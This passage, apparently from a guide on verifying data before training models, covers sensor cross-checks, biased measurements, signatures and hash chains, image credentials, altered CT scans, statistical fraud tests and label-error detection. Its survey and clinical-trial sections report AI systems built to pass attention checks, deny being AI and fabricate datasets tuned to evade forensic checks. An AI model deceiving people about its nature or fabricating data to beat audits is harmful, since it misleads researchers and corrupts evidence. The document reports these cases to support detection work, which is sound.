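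A second crash, in Ethiopia in March 2019, killed 157 people after another false angle-of-attack reading activated MCAS. In 2020 the US Federal Aviation Administration required a redesign in which the software compares readings from both angle-of-attack sensors, which the aircraft already had, and disables MCAS if they differ by more than 5.5°. Comparing two sensors doesn't show which one is wrong, but the software can disable MCAS without knowing that because the pilots can fly without it.

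### Errors that a whole dataset shares

Comparing instruments reveals only errors that they don't share. If every thermometer in the store came from a batch that reads 3 °C too low, their readings would agree as well as the false set (13, 13, 26) did, even without an attacker. Adding a fourth thermometer from the same batch would make the wrong value look better supported. Detecting the shared error requires a reference standard without that fault.

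#### Pulse oximeters

A pulse oximeter estimates a patient's blood oxygen saturation by shining light through the skin. Skin pigment absorbs some of the light, so a calibration that works for light skin may be wrong for dark skin. Measuring the oxygen in a sample of arterial blood is harder but doesn't depend on light passing through skin.

Sjoding, Dickson and colleagues (2020), in *Racial Bias in Pulse Oximetry Measurement*, used hospital records to compare oximeter readings with blood-sample measurements of oxygen saturation taken at most ten minutes apart. They had 10,789 pairs of measurements from 1,609 patients at the University of Michigan, and 37,308 pairs from 8,392 intensive-care patients at 178 hospitals. They counted how often the blood sample was below 88% when the oximeter gave a fairly reassuring 92% to 96%.

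| Patients | Michigan | 178 hospitals |
|---|---|---|
| Black | 88 of 749 (11.7%) | 160 of 939 (17.0%) |
| White | 99 of 2,778 (3.6%) | 546 of 8,795 (6.2%) |

The oximeters missed low oxygen about three times as often in Black patients. The miss rate for the two Michigan groups combined was 5.3%, which hides this difference. Finding it therefore required checking the oximeters against an independent measurement separately for each group, and someone had to suspect which groups to compare.

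The study used recorded race as a stand-in for skin tone, which varies widely within each racial group. It included only patients whose doctors had ordered a blood sample, so the rates may not apply to healthier people. The gap appeared in both sets of hospitals, so these limits cast more doubt on its exact size than on its existence.

Regulators have since proposed stricter testing. In its 2013 guidance, the US Food and Drug Administration asked manufacturers to test a pulse oximeter on at least ten healthy people, including at least two with dark skin or 15% of the group, whichever was larger. Its draft guidance of January 2025, *Pulse Oximeters for Medical Purposes*, recommends at least 150 people with a wide range of skin tones. The larger group is an improvement because two people are far too few to measure an error that varies from person to person. But better tests for new devices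 won't correct the readings that hospitals have already stored, and models trained on those readings will learn the error.

#### Health costs as a measure of illness

In the next case, the records were correct. Hospitals in the United States used a commercial algorithm to find patients who needed extra help with complex illnesses. It predicted each patient's future health costs and treated a high predicted cost as a sign of serious illness. *Dissecting Racial Bias in an Algorithm Used to Manage the Health of Populations* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined the algorithm's scores for 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients at one large hospital.

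The algorithm predicted costs about equally well for Black and White patients, so a developer who tested it against billing records would have had little reason to worry. The researchers instead compared its scores with the number of active chronic conditions in each patient's medical record. At the score that automatically qualified a patient for the programme, Black patients averaged 4.8 such conditions and White patients averaged 3.8.

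The disparity arose because the health system spent about $1,800 a year less on Black patients than on other patients with the same number of chronic conditions. Poorer access to care was probably one reason. Cost was therefore a biased measure of illness, even if every bill was accurate. Removing the disparity would have raised the proportion of automatically qualifying patients who were Black from 17.7% to 46.5%.

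More billing data could not have solved this, because they would have contained the same difference in spending. The researchers worked with the manufacturer to change the prediction target to a combination of health and cost, and tested the new version on about 3.7 million patients. Among patients with the same high scores, a measure of how much sicker Black patients were than White patients fell by 84%.

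A count of chronic conditions includes only conditions that have been diagnosed. If Black patients have less access to care, doctors may miss more of their illnesses, and the count will understate the gap. The researchers also compared blood pressure and laboratory results, such as blood sugar in patients with diabetes, and found that Black patients were sicker at the same score. These measurements don't depend on a doctor's diagnosis, but they exist only for patients who were tested.

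## Verifying where a record came from

The laboratory results that exposed the health algorithm's bias were good evidence only if they hadn't been changed after the laboratory sent them. Someone who alters a result on its way to the archive can keep the format valid and the value plausible. Digital signatures, hash chains and device attestation let a recipient check parts of a record's history, but they don't check whether the value accurately measured the patient's blood or the air in a store.

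### Signatures and hash chains

A *hash function* turns a record of any length into a fixed-length number, the record's *hash*. The same record always gives the same hash, and with a good function nobody can in practice find two different records with the same hash. To sign a record, a device transforms the hash with a private key that only it holds. Anyone with the matching public key can reverse the transformation and compare the result with the hash of the record they received.

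RSA, a widely used signature scheme, works with remainders. In a toy version, the public key is the pair 33 and 3, and the private key is 7. Suppose the record "4.1 °C at 09:00" has the hash 4. The device computes 4⁷ = 16,384, divides by 33 and sends the remainder, 16, as the signature. The recipient computes 16³ = 4,096, divides by 33 and gets the remainder 4, which matches the record's hash. If someone changes the record so that its hash is 9, the recipient still gets 4 from the signature and rejects the record. With numbers this small, anyone could work out the private key. Real RSA keys typically use numbers of more than 600 digits, and no practical way is known to work out the private key from numbers that large.

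A valid signature proves that someone with the private key signed this record and that nobody has changed it since. To connect the key with a particular thermometer, the recipient needs a *certificate*, a statement signed by the manufacturer or another trusted party. A thief who copies the private key can sign forgeries that pass verification. Signatures also don't reveal missing records, because the remaining records stay valid when one is deleted.

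A *hash chain* makes deletions visible by including the previous hash in each new one:

h_t = H(h_(t−1), r_t)

where r_t is the new record and H the hash function. As a toy example, multiply the previous value by 7, add the temperature in tenths of a degree and keep the last two digits, starting from zero. Someone then hides a warm hour by changing 7.1 °C to 4.1 °C.

| Time | Original reading | Chain value | Altered reading | Chain value |
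|---|---|---|---|---|
| 08:00 | 4.1 °C | 41 | 4.1 °C | 41 |
| 09:00 | 7.1 °C | 58 | 4.1 °C | 28 |
| 10:00 | 4.3 °C | 49 | 4.3 °C | 39 |

Deleting the 09:00 record would also give a wrong final value, 30. But a person who controls the log can recalculate the whole chain, so someone else has to keep a copy of the latest value. If the store sends it to an insurer every evening, nobody can later change, remove or reorder that day's records without causing a mismatch. The chain can't detect a reading that an employee invents at 09:00, because the false reading is already in the chain when the store sends the value that evening.

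### Device attestation

A device can sign false readings if someone has replaced its software, for example with a program that subtracts 3 °C from each reading before signing it. *Device attestation* lets a server check the software. As the device starts, each piece of software hashes the next before running it, and a protected chip records the hashes. The server sends a fresh random number so that the device can't reuse an old answer. The chip signs that number together with the hashes, using a key certified by the manufacturer, and the server compares the hashes with those of known software.

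This proves that known software started on a certified device. Someone may still exploit a flaw in that software after start-up, when the recorded hashes no longer change. In describing the protection behind the Pixel 10 camera, Google (2025) acknowledges that any claim depends on the integrity of the app and the operating system, and that both need current security patches.

### One reading from sensor to model

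Suppose a controller in the store converts the sensor's voltage into a temperature, signs it and sends it to a server. The server adds the record to a hash chain, and another program averages the day's readings for the model. The table shows which technique would expose a false value introduced at each stage.

| Stage | What goes wrong | Signature | Hash chain | Attestation of the controller |
|---|---|---|---|---|
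| Air at the sensor | Someone puts an ice pack beside it | No | No | No |
| Wire to the controller | Another device supplies the voltage | No | No | No |
| Controller | An altered program subtracts 3 °C | No | No | Yes, if it was there at start-up |
| Network | Someone changes 7.1 to 4.1 | Yes | No | No |
| Archive | Someone deletes the 09:00 record | No | Yes, given an outside copy of the latest value | No |
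| Preparation for the model | A program mistakes Fahrenheit for Celsius | No | No | No |

Moving the signature into the sensor would protect readings on the wire, but the ice pack would still fool the sensor. In the last row, the controller signed 24 hourly readings, but its signatures can't cover an average that another program calculated from them. That program has to verify the signatures on the readings, then sign the average along with the hashes of the readings it used.

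### Content credentials for images

Photographs go through many such steps as people crop, compress and republish them. The Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), founded in 2021, maintains a standard for recording this history. A camera or editing program attaches a *manifest*, a signed record containing a hash of the image and statements about how the image was made or edited. Users know manifests as content credentials. According to TV Technology's *The AI Dilemma*, a validator can check that a manifest belongs to an image and that the image still matches it. The validator can't establish that the statements are accurate, that nothing happened before the first signature, or that the signer deserves trust.

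Adoption has grown quickly. In 2023, Leica sold the first camera with the standard built in. Lynch and Hanna (2025) announced in *How Pixel and Android are bringing a new level of trust* that the Pixel 10's camera app would attach credentials to every photo, with the highest security rating C2PA then defined. Canon's system for newsrooms launched in Europe, the Middle East and Africa in May 2026, initially for two camera models (Digital Camera World, *Canon rolls out C2PA-compliant image verification for professional newsrooms*). TikTok joined the coalition's steering committee in July, by which time it had labelled more than 3 billion items as AI-generated, according to C2PA (2026). That total also includes labels based on invisible watermarks and creators' declarations, so it does not measure how many items carried credentials.

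Many images lose their credentials through format changes, resizing, heavy compression or uploads to services that discard the data, according to Cnews.cz's *„Podívejte se na ruce“ už nestačí, AI obrázky dostávají digitální rodný list*. PetaPixel's *Photo Mechanic to Support C2PA, Giving Photographers Proof of Authorship* (2026) reports that the maker of Photo Mechanic, a program press photographers have used for decades, was still developing support for credentials in February 2026. The company also noted that most cameras that sign photos lack trusted timestamps. An image without credentials may therefore be genuine, and a newsroom that rejected all such images would lose most of its real ones.

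False images with valid credentials are a worse problem. In September 2025, a forum user showed that a Nikon Z6 III would sign an image whose main content its sensor had never captured. DOCMA's *Ein C2PA-Stempel, der lügt* reports that Nikon suspended its authentication service and later revoked every certificate it had issued. In *C2PA Cameras Do Not Survive Contact With Reality*, Buchanan (2026) reports obtaining credentials that identify an AI-generated image as an unedited Pixel photo, though this is the researcher's own account.

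In most C2PA cameras, the main processor signs the image, so the wire from the sensor is unprotected, as it is in the store. PetaPixel's *Researchers Come Up With Foolproof Method to Certify Real Photos* (2026) describes a chip from ETH Zurich that signs inside the sensor. Using it would require camera makers to redesign their hardware. Apple (2026) has since put a signing sensor in the iPhone 18 Pro models. In an optional mode, the sensor signs the raw data and an earliest possible capture time, and the phone adds a latest possible time soon after. If the owner wants a viewable version, Apple's servers check that the sensor and phone belong together, process the image as little as possible and sign the result.

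None of these methods is foolproof, because a sensor can sign an accurate photograph of a screen. Gregory (2026) notes in *Will Apple’s ‘Reference Image’ Feature Help Defend Against AI Manipulation?* that Apple's technical paper doesn't specify whether the company's fraud analysis looks for such photographs. Sony's *Camera Authenticity Solution* includes a depth check intended to distinguish a three-dimensional subject from a flat screen. This check doesn't address staged scenes, which also have depth.

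### Detectors of synthetic images

A synthetic-image detector can check any image, even one without credentials, by examining its pixels. It is usually a classifier trained on real photographs and the output of known image generators. It gives only a probability, and its accuracy depends heavily on which generators were in its training data.

A detector's accuracy can depend heavily on which image generator it was trained on. In GenImage, a 2023 benchmark, a standard neural network trained on images from Stable Diffusion 1.4 correctly classified 99.9% of test images when the synthetic ones came from the same generator, but only 54.9% when they came from Midjourney. Guessing would have scored 50%. Later detectors do better on this benchmark, but its generators are now old. A buyer should ask for results on generators released after the detector's training data were collected, and on images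 compressed and resized the way social networks do it.

A better generator doesn't make a provenance signature any easier to forge, but credentials help only when an image comes from a participating device and still carries them. A watermark in the pixels survives more edits than a manifest but carries less information, and it identifies only images whose generator added one. I'd treat a valid credential as stronger evidence than a detector's score, provided that the issuer has not revoked it and the signing device has no known flaw.

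### Altered medical scans

Hospital scans are better candidates for signatures than news photographs because they follow a short, well-defined route from scanner to archive to radiologist. *CT-GAN* (Mirsky, Mahler and colleagues, 2019) showed how scans can be altered when that route is unprotected. The researchers trained neural networks to add or remove signs of lung cancer in CT scans, which are three-dimensional X-ray images. The software cuts out a small cube of the scan, fills its centre with generated tissue that fits the surroundings, and pastes it back, leaving the file a valid medical image.

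Three radiologists then diagnosed 80 scans without knowing that 60 of them were altered. A screening model that had won a $1 million competition for diagnosing lung cancer received the same scans.

| Scans | Error | Three radiologists | Screening model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cancer added | Reported cancer | 89 of 90 readings | 30 of 30 scans |
| Cancer removed | Found no cancer | 81 of 90 readings | 26 of 30 scans |
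| Unaltered, with cancer | Found no cancer | 1 of 30 readings | 0 of 10 scans |
| Unaltered, without cancer | Reported cancer | 0 of 30 readings | 0 of 10 scans |

The paper describes the model as completely fooled, but its results include the four scans in which the model still found cancer after the removal. The last two rows show that the radiologists and the model were good at judging lungs, but the lungs in the altered scans looked plausible. When the radiologists were asked afterwards, only one had noticed anything odd, which was some noise at the site of one removal.

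Warning the radiologists about the attack helped only a little. In a second trial with 20 scans, they knew to look for tampering. Together they recognized 2 of 30 removals, and they suspected a removal at 5 of 23 sites where nobody had changed anything. They still mistook added cancers for real ones in 60% of cases according to the paper's introduction, or 70% according to its results section. Cruder forgeries were much easier to detect. When the researchers pasted real tumours into ten healthy scans, one radiologist identified all ten, but also called three of ten genuine scans fake.

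With only three radiologists and 100 scans, the study's rates are imprecise, and its neural networks date from 2019. However, the researchers tested the route into the scans at a real hospital. With its permission, they connected a small device between a CT scanner's workstation and the archive, and intercepted a scan of a medical dummy. The scan was sent unencrypted. The supplier of the archive software, which had more than 2,000 installations, told them that encrypting this traffic was not common practice.

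Mirsky and colleagues recommend encrypting the traffic and having the scanner sign each scan, which they consider the best way to detect alterations. The standard file format for medical images can already hold signatures, but the researchers had never found a hospital archive using them. They add that someone must check that the certificates are valid and that the radiologists' viewing software verifies the signatures. If the workstation that controls the scanner does the signing, an intruder there could alter a scan before it is signed, and the signature would still be valid. The researchers include that workstation in their list of targets.

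Detecting edits from the image alone looked less promising. The researchers tried an existing method that finds edited areas by looking for breaks in a camera's noise pattern. It didn't work on the altered scans without adaptation, because a CT scanner reconstructs its images mathematically, which changes the noise.

### When an authentic device misleads

The main objection to relying on provenance is that a secure processor will sign both false and true readings. Someone who can influence the sensor does not need to alter the data. Researchers have used sound from an online video to control the output of a phone's motion sensor, and radio interference to make a thermometer show −1,409 °F, which is below absolute zero. In both cases the software is genuine and the signature is valid, so cryptographic checks do not detect the error. Detecting it requires evidence about the physical world,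 such as a cross-check against a sensor that works on a different principle.

In a demonstration published in February 2020, the artist Simon Weckert pulled a handcart containing 99 second-hand smartphones through Berlin, and Google Maps showed a traffic jam on a nearly empty street. He didn't need to interfere with any sensor. According to 9to5Google's *Google Maps ‘hack’ uses 99 smartphones to create virtual traffic jams*, every phone had its own active SIM card and was running navigation. A Google spokesperson confirmed that Maps normally treats many such devices in one place as evidence of a jam.

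Each of Weckert's 99 phones was a real device running the real app at roughly the position it reported. If each had signed its position and passed attestation, the map would still have shown the jam. The mistake was to infer 99 slow drivers from 99 slow phones. Checking each record separately can't expose that mistake, because it concerns how the records relate to one another. Weckert told Android Authority that developers concentrate on measures such as encryption, but that something far simpler can often defeat the technical side.

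The trick was also fragile. Weckert found that the phones had no effect when the cart stood still, and he often had to pull it up and down the same street. When another vehicle using Maps drove past, Maps showed the street as normal again. Presumably one car moving at full speed is strong evidence that a road is clear, even if many slow phones are on it. The car provided evidence independent of the cart, which another phone in the cart could not have done.

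### What provenance is still good for

Verifying a record's provenance reduces the number of people who could have falsified it. Anyone with access to the network, the server or the archive could have changed an unsigned temperature. If the signature, the hash chain and the attestation all pass, only someone who could reach the sensor or its wire, steal the key or exploit a flaw in the controller could have falsified the reading. Reaching the sensor means going to the store, which may have a door log, and falsifying a thousand stores this way takes a thousand visits. Weckert similarly had to walk a long way with 99 phones. If Maps had accepted position reports from any computer imitating a phone, he could have invented thousands of drivers from his desk. A flaw shared by every controller would remove the need to visit each store, since one attack could then work everywhere.

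Recording where data came from also helps after someone discovers a bad source. Suppose 20 stores each log one sensor reading an hour, and on 1 October an engineer finds that one sensor has been faulty since 1 March. If each record identifies its sensor, the engineer can remove the 5,136 suspect readings and keep the other 97,584. Without that information, the engineer must either discard all 102,720 readings or train on the errors.

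In the aircraft simulation described earlier, the server could discard the drifting aircraft's updates only because it had a record of which aircraft sent each update. Such records may be missing in practice, since only nine of the 27 studies that Gopinath and colleagues reviewed cover tracing data through its versions and processing steps.

How many images lose their credentials in a revocation depends on how precisely the system identifies its sources. When Nikon revoked all its certificates, genuine photographs lost their valid credentials along with the forgeries. Apple's system can revoke just the images from one suspect sensor, which Gregory counts among its strengths. But a signature that identifies one camera can also help to identify a photographer who needs to stay anonymous. Apple therefore puts the same signature on every finished image, so the public can't use it to tell phones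 apart and must rely on Apple to trace an image.

Removing records from an archive doesn't remove their influence on a model that has already learned from them. To remove that influence, the team must retrain the model or use an unlearning method, and it needs to know which records went into which version. The team can keep track of this with little overhead by saving a list of record hashes with each trained model, but it must do so at the time of training.

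## Auditing stored data before training on it

Removing a bad record is easy before training but much harder once a model has learned from it. Teams therefore audit stored data first, looking for fake records, real records with wrong values or labels, and examples that someone planted to change the model's behaviour.

An auditor can examine the whole dataset at once, which is an advantage over checking records as they arrive. Although a single invented temperature reading of 4.1 °C can look just like a real one, a year of invented readings may have an unusual distribution of digits, too many repeated values or no relation to the log of door openings.

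### Invented records

#### Averages that cannot exist

Suppose a table reports a mean of 3.45 for 28 people who answered a question on a scale of whole numbers. Their answers must add up to a whole number, but a total of 96 gives a mean of 3.43 and a total of 97 gives 3.46, so no set of 28 whole-number answers can have a mean of 3.45.

*The GRIM test* (Brown and Heathers, 2016) turned this arithmetic into a general check. When a table gives the mean of N people's answers to two decimal places, only about N of the 100 possible decimal endings can occur. For 28 people, a mean mistyped at random has about a 72% chance of being impossible. The chance falls to 25% for 75 people and to zero for 100 or more. Percentages with one decimal place can be tested for samples of up to 1,000. For example, 29.1% of 847 people is impossible, because 246 people make 29.0% and 247 make 29.2%.

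The test gives false alarms when the auditor misunderstands how someone calculated the mean. If only 22 of the 28 people answered, a mean of 3.45 is possible, since 76/22 rounds to it. Averaging several questions per person also makes more means possible. A mean of 3.78 is impossible for 21 people who answered one question, but possible if each person's score is the average of three answers, because 238/63 rounds to 3.78. Rounding can also cause false alarms. If 88 people score 275 points in total, the mean is exactly 3.125, which some software rounds to 3.13 and some to 3.12. Brown and Heathers accept either.

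Brown and Heathers searched 260 articles from leading psychology journals and found 71 with means that they could check using their GRIM test, which tests whether a reported mean of whole-number data is possible for the sample size. In 36 of these articles, at least one mean was impossible, and 16 had several. Brown and Heathers asked for the data behind 21 articles and received nine sets. All nine confirmed at least one reporting error, but only two articles needed extensive corrections. An impossible mean proves that something is wrong but doesn't show the cause or the correct value, so these results don't mean that half the articles contained invented data.

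A related test, GRIMMER, checks standard deviations. As scrutiny's *GRIMMER basics* explains, the mean must pass GRIM, and some set of whole numbers with a total consistent with that mean must produce the reported standard deviation. Five whole-number answers with a mean of 3.00 can have a standard deviation of 0.71 or 1.00, but not 0.85.

Both tests suit datasets compiled from published summaries. They detect an invented mean, but not a mean correctly calculated from 28 invented answers. Detecting invented answers requires the individual records.

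#### Digits, duplicates and relations between columns

People who make up numbers tend to favour some digits. Suppose an archive holds 300 pallet weights between 200 and 600 kg, to the nearest kilogram. Each last digit should appear about 30 times. If 0 and 5 appear only 14 times each, perhaps because someone thought that round numbers would look suspicious, and the other eight digits appear 34 times each, the usual measure of the mismatch is

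χ² = Σ (observed − expected)² / expected = 21.3

Genuine weights would give a value above 16.9 only 5% of the time, so the test raises an alarm. But a working scale that rounds to the nearest 5 kg would give a far larger value. The cold store's temperatures would also fail if they all lie between 3.8 and 4.4 °C, because the last digits 5, 6 and 7 would never appear.

Under Benford's law, about 30% of the values in many datasets that span several powers of ten begin with 1, and fewer than 5% begin with 9. Auditors sometimes use this pattern to screen for fraud, but it doesn't apply to the store, where every genuine reading begins with 3 or 4. *No Value Is Better Than a Wrong Value* (Manoj, Aiyer and colleagues, 2026) advises against using such tests to filter measurements of a single material, because the tests have little power at that scale.

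Duplicates can be a sign that someone copied old records to fill gaps. Some also occur by chance, because the number of pairs grows faster than the number of records. A table of 1,000 records contains 499,500 pairs, so if two unrelated records match with a probability of one in 100,000, the auditor should expect about five matching pairs. Other duplicates have an innocent cause, such as someone saving a document under two filenames. These still need removing, but they aren't evidence of fraud.

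Relations between columns are harder to fake than individual values because the forger has to think of each relation and preserve it. For example, age should agree with date of birth, and a store's refrigeration compressor should use more power when the store warms up. Checking these relations can cause false alarms if the auditor has assumed a relation without verifying it. Running many tests also makes false alarms more likely. Twenty independent tests at the 5% significance level have a 64% chance of flagging at least one problem in sound data.

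#### An eye-surgery trial invented with GPT-4

In November 2023, a group led by the ophthalmologist Giuseppe Giannaccare reported in *JAMA Ophthalmology* that it had used GPT-4 to invent data for a trial of two corneal transplant operations. According to Pesquisa FAPESP's *Study shows potential for ChatGPT to fabricate and defraud clinical trial results* (2024), the invented data favoured one operation, although a real trial with 77 participants had found similar results for both up to two years after surgery.

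The journal *Nature* asked the biostatisticians Jack Wilkinson and Zewen Lu to examine the dataset. They found names that didn't match the patients' recorded sex, too many ages ending in 7 or 8, and no correlation between eye measurements before and after surgery. In a separate examination, *Can ChatGPT generate a RCT dataset that isn’t recognized by forensic experts?* used a short program to find further flaws. The table's last column gives innocent reasons a genuine trial might fail the same check.

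| Check | Result in the invented trial | How genuine data could fail |
|---|---|---|
| Missing values | None at all | Staff removed incomplete records beforehand |
| Names and sex | Did not always match | Typing errors, or names that both sexes use |
| Ages | Many patients aged exactly 17 | Recruitment through a youth clinic |
| Dates of surgery | Some at weekends | The clinic operates on Saturdays |
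| Visual acuity | Only five different values | A coarse eye chart |
| Before and after surgery | No correlation | Surgery removes most of the original differences |

Wilkinson and Lu disagree with the blogger about the last row. They counted the missing correlation against the dataset, while he wrote that he wouldn't expect a high one. Someone who knows eye surgery has to settle this, because a statistician who doesn't could accuse an honest team of faking data.

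The flaws were also easy to correct once someone had listed them. In *Exploring Detection Methods for Synthetic Medical Datasets Created With a Large Language Model*, Taloni, Coco and colleagues (2025) used a newer model, GPT-4o, to fabricate 12 more datasets. They ran 304 tests on these datasets and found 103 signs of fabrication, including weekend visits and very weak correlations. They then gave a customized version of the model detailed instructions for avoiding such signs and had it produce 12 new datasets. Only 14 of 304 tests on the new datasets found anything, and four of the datasets passed as authentic.

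If each test had a 5% false-positive rate, genuine data would have failed about 15 of the 304 tests, and the refined forgeries failed 14. This shows that a published list of checks is much less useful against a forger who has read it. The figures cover only invented data, so they don't measure how many genuine trials the tests would flag. For a clinical trial, an auditor can ask for evidence outside the table, such as the trial's registration, the consent forms or the hospital's operating schedule.

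#### Survey answers written by AI

Online surveys have a similar problem, because researchers rarely meet their respondents. Researchers add attention checks, such as an instruction to choose a particular answer, to filter out careless respondents and simple bots. In *The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research*, Westwood (2025) built an AI respondent that passed 99.8% of 6,000 standard attention checks.

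Its answers also passed many checks on the relations between variables. The respondent took on a different invented identity in each trial, and the rent it reported rose with income. When it posed as someone over 65, it reported having children but spending no time at children's sports events. It named 74.8% of US state capitals correctly, a score high enough that it might have given it away. But its accuracy varied with its supposed education, from 30% for people who hadn't finished high school to 95.5% for those with postgraduate degrees.

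Westwood measured what such a respondent can do but did not measure how many exist. Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026) accept that AI may cause problems for surveys but argue that Westwood overstates the case and conflates different risks. *PNAS*, which published Westwood's article, rejected their reply. One of these critics works for Prolific, which recruits survey participants, and another used to advise it. Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* describes another study with ties to Prolific that found no such infiltration yet. An outside researcher, Natalia Pinzón, called that study rigorous but saw coordinated fraud by humans as a broader threat.

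Fraudulent survey respondents can look like bots even when they are human. In the Association for Psychological Science's *The Biggest Threat to Online Data Collection Is Humans, Not Bots*, the researcher Litman reports that many apparent bots were people abroad with poor English who wanted the payment. Westwood cites a 2024 Prolific sample in which 34.3% of respondents said they had used AI to answer open-ended questions. That figure is better evidence of AI-assisted answers than of fully automated respondents.

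Wang, Mamaev and Leckie (2026), in *Towards Detecting AI-Assisted Responses in Online Surveys*, tested the detection of AI-assisted answers using three surveys from before 2020, whose original answers were almost certainly written by people. They had language models write answers from scratch, polish human ones, or imitate a particular respondent throughout a survey. Existing detectors of AI text worked well on answers written from scratch, but on the imitations the best detector for each setting averaged an AUROC of only 0.61 (guessing scores 0.5).

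Looking at all of a respondent's answers together worked better. In one survey, the human respondents typically answered two optional questions and the AI ones ten. In another, the AI answers varied only half as much in length. Wang and colleagues combined four such signs:

score = max over signs of (respondent's value − human median) / human spread

This method counts a difference as positive when it points in the direction typical of AI, and it takes the medians and spreads from the complete answers of as few as five respondents known to be human. The average AUROC rose to 0.75, but with the threshold set to flag 5% of humans, the method caught only 27.7% of the AI respondents. If 100 of 1,000 respondents were AI, it would correctly flag about 28 of them and wrongly flag 45 humans. Those humans would tend to be the ones whose answers were all of similar length, so deleting everyone flagged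 could remove some of the most careful respondents.

Data about how someone filled in the form can supply evidence that the answers lack. *A Penny for Your Prompts* (2026) reports that copying and pasting was a relatively reliable sign of AI use. The AI agents in its experiments also often identified themselves as AI and declined to answer. Westwood's respondent, which was instructed to pass as human, never identified itself as AI when asked directly, and neither did seven of nine other models. Asking therefore helps detect ordinary agents but not ones built to deceive. *The Race between Agentic AI Capabilities and Data Quality Control* (2026) found that different models fail different kinds of attention check, and that some checks leave clues in the web page's code that agents can use to pass them. A varied set of checks without such clues should catch more agents than one standard question,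 at least until the models improve.

### Wrong values and labels

#### Confident learning

People also mislabel data by accident. *Confident learning* (Northcutt, Jiang and Chuang, 2021) looks for labels that disagree with a model's predictions. It splits the data into parts and predicts the labels in each part with a model trained on the others, so that the predictions don't just repeat memorized labels.

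Suppose inspectors have labelled eight records from the store "safe" or "at risk". The model gives these probabilities:

| Record | Inspector's label | P(safe) | P(at risk) | Confident prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Safe | 0.95 | 0.05 | Safe |
| B | Safe | 0.95 | 0.05 | Safe |
| C | Safe | 0.40 | 0.60 | None |
| D | Safe | 0.10 | 0.90 | At risk |
| E | At risk | 0.05 | 0.95 | At risk |
| F | At risk | 0.15 | 0.85 | At risk |
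| G | At risk | 0.40 | 0.60 | None |
| H | At risk | 0.80 | 0.20 | Safe |

The threshold for each class is the average probability the model gives that class across the records labeled with it. For "safe", this is (0.95 + 0.95 + 0.40 + 0.10)/4 = 0.60. For "at risk", it is (0.95 + 0.85 + 0.60 + 0.20)/4 = 0.65. A prediction is confident if it reaches the threshold for its class. The software flags records D and H because their confident predictions contradict their labels.

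The model gives record C a 0.60 probability of being "at risk", which is below the threshold of 0.65, so the record isn't flagged. A rule that flagged every disagreement would flag it. The thresholds adjust for a model that is generally more confident about one class than another, which reduces false alarms.

The method also estimates how many labels are wrong. Of the three confident predictions among records labelled "safe", one contradicts the label, as does one of the three among records labelled "at risk". Each group has four records, so scaling up gives an estimate of 1.33 wrong labels per class, or a third of all labels. Eight records are too few for a reliable estimate, but the same calculation works on larger datasets.

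Confident learning assumes that the chance of a mistake depends only on a record's true class. This assumption fails if inspectors always mislabel goods from one supplier. The model can learn to repeat their error, and the method then flags the rare records from that supplier that someone labelled correctly. The method also can't detect an error shared by all the labels, such as using health costs to measure illness.

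For *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks* (2021), Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller applied the method to the test sets of ten widely used benchmarks. Paid reviewers checked the flagged labels and confirmed an average of 51% as errors. On average across the ten test sets, at least 3.3% of the labels were wrong. In ImageNet's validation set of 50,000 photographs, the reviewers confirmed 2,916 errors, nearly 6%. Both error rates are minimums, because nobody reviewed the labels that the software hadn't flagged.

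Such errors can change which model looks best. Large models tended to reproduce the wrong labels more often than small ones, which raised their scores on the original test. Northcutt and colleagues calculated that, on ImageNet with corrected labels, the small network ResNet-18 would beat the larger ResNet-50 if the prevalence of originally mislabelled images rose by 6%. A team should therefore clean its test set at least as carefully as its training set. The 51% figure means that deleting every flagged record would have removed nearly as many correct labels as wrong ones.

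#### Values copied from the scientific literature

Manoj and colleagues studied a database of electro-optic coefficients, which describe how strongly a voltage changes the way a crystal bends light. No curated collection of the measured values existed, so the team used a language model, GPT-4o, to extract them from papers. Extraction can produce errors that look like ordinary data. An earlier run recorded a coefficient of 110 for one crystal, but 110 was the direction in which the samples were cut. Another record listed a temperature of 5 K, taken from the phrase "5 kV/cm".

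In the latest run, the software extracted 816 candidate values. Automatic rules accepted 414, held 215 for review and rejected 187, recording a reason each time. Not all of the 402 held or rejected values were errors. Many described properties that the database doesn't cover, and a strict rule held some labels only because their notation was unusual.

The researchers then compared 112 accepted values from three papers with reference values they had compiled by hand. Only 64 matched in every respect, and 30 were definitely defective. Eleven of the 112 were correct numbers stored under the wrong component of the crystal. Further checks that needed no reference values flagged 29 records, including 21 of the 30 defective ones. Five of the flagged records were correct.

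The most useful checks came from physics. A crystal's symmetry forces some coefficients to be zero, so a non-zero value for any of them must be an error. The software had applied this rule to only one class of crystal, and the researchers describe extending it to the others as the easiest improvement in the study. Equations that link different properties caught other mistakes. For one crystal, two extracted values implied that a third should be 103, but the database had 10.73. The roughly tenfold difference suggested a unit error.

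If several papers report the same quantity, the software can also compare them. It takes the base-10 logarithm y of each value and calculates

z = 0.6745 × (y − median) / max(MAD, δ)

where MAD is the median distance from the median, and the floor δ stops small differences between laboratories from raising alarms. Suppose five papers give 98, 100, 102, 105 and 10. The median is 100, and with a floor of 0.04 the value of 10 has a score of −16.9, far beyond the alarm limit of 3.5. Because it is exactly ten times too small, the software also proposes 100 as a repair, but keeps the original. This comparison needs at least three reports, and it fails if most of them copied the same mistake.

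The researchers simulated a literature with 400 materials and about 1,300 records, 15% of them wrong, so that they could measure detection with every error known. Together, the checks found 81% of the errors, and 85% of their flags were correct. The checks found only 55% of the values assigned to the wrong material, which often look plausible. Reviewing the 10% of records ranked most suspicious found 64% of the errors, compared with 10% for a random sample of the same size.

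The simulated error rates don't predict those of a real database, as Manoj and colleagues acknowledge. The three audited papers were dense and old, and one was a scan, so a typical modern paper probably yields fewer errors. The analysis scripts haven't been released, which makes the results harder to check. The audit is still a useful warning, because more than a quarter of the values that had passed a strict set of rules were defective.

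#### When to leave a value blank

Manoj and colleagues argue that a doubtful value should stay out of the training data. Common training methods square each error, so a large mistake has an outsized effect. On their logarithmic scale, a value wrong by a factor of 1,000 has an error of 3 and adds 9 to the total squared error. A typical correct record adds about 0.0019, so one such mistake counts as much as nearly 5,000 correct records.

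Mistakes do even more harm when researchers search for the best material. In the simulation, with 15% of the records wrong, 89% of the twenty largest values were errors, and cleaning reduced that share to 1%. Even with only 5% of the records wrong, the share before cleaning was 39%. Researchers could spend months in the laboratory pursuing a falsely high value, whereas a blank would only have made them miss one candidate.

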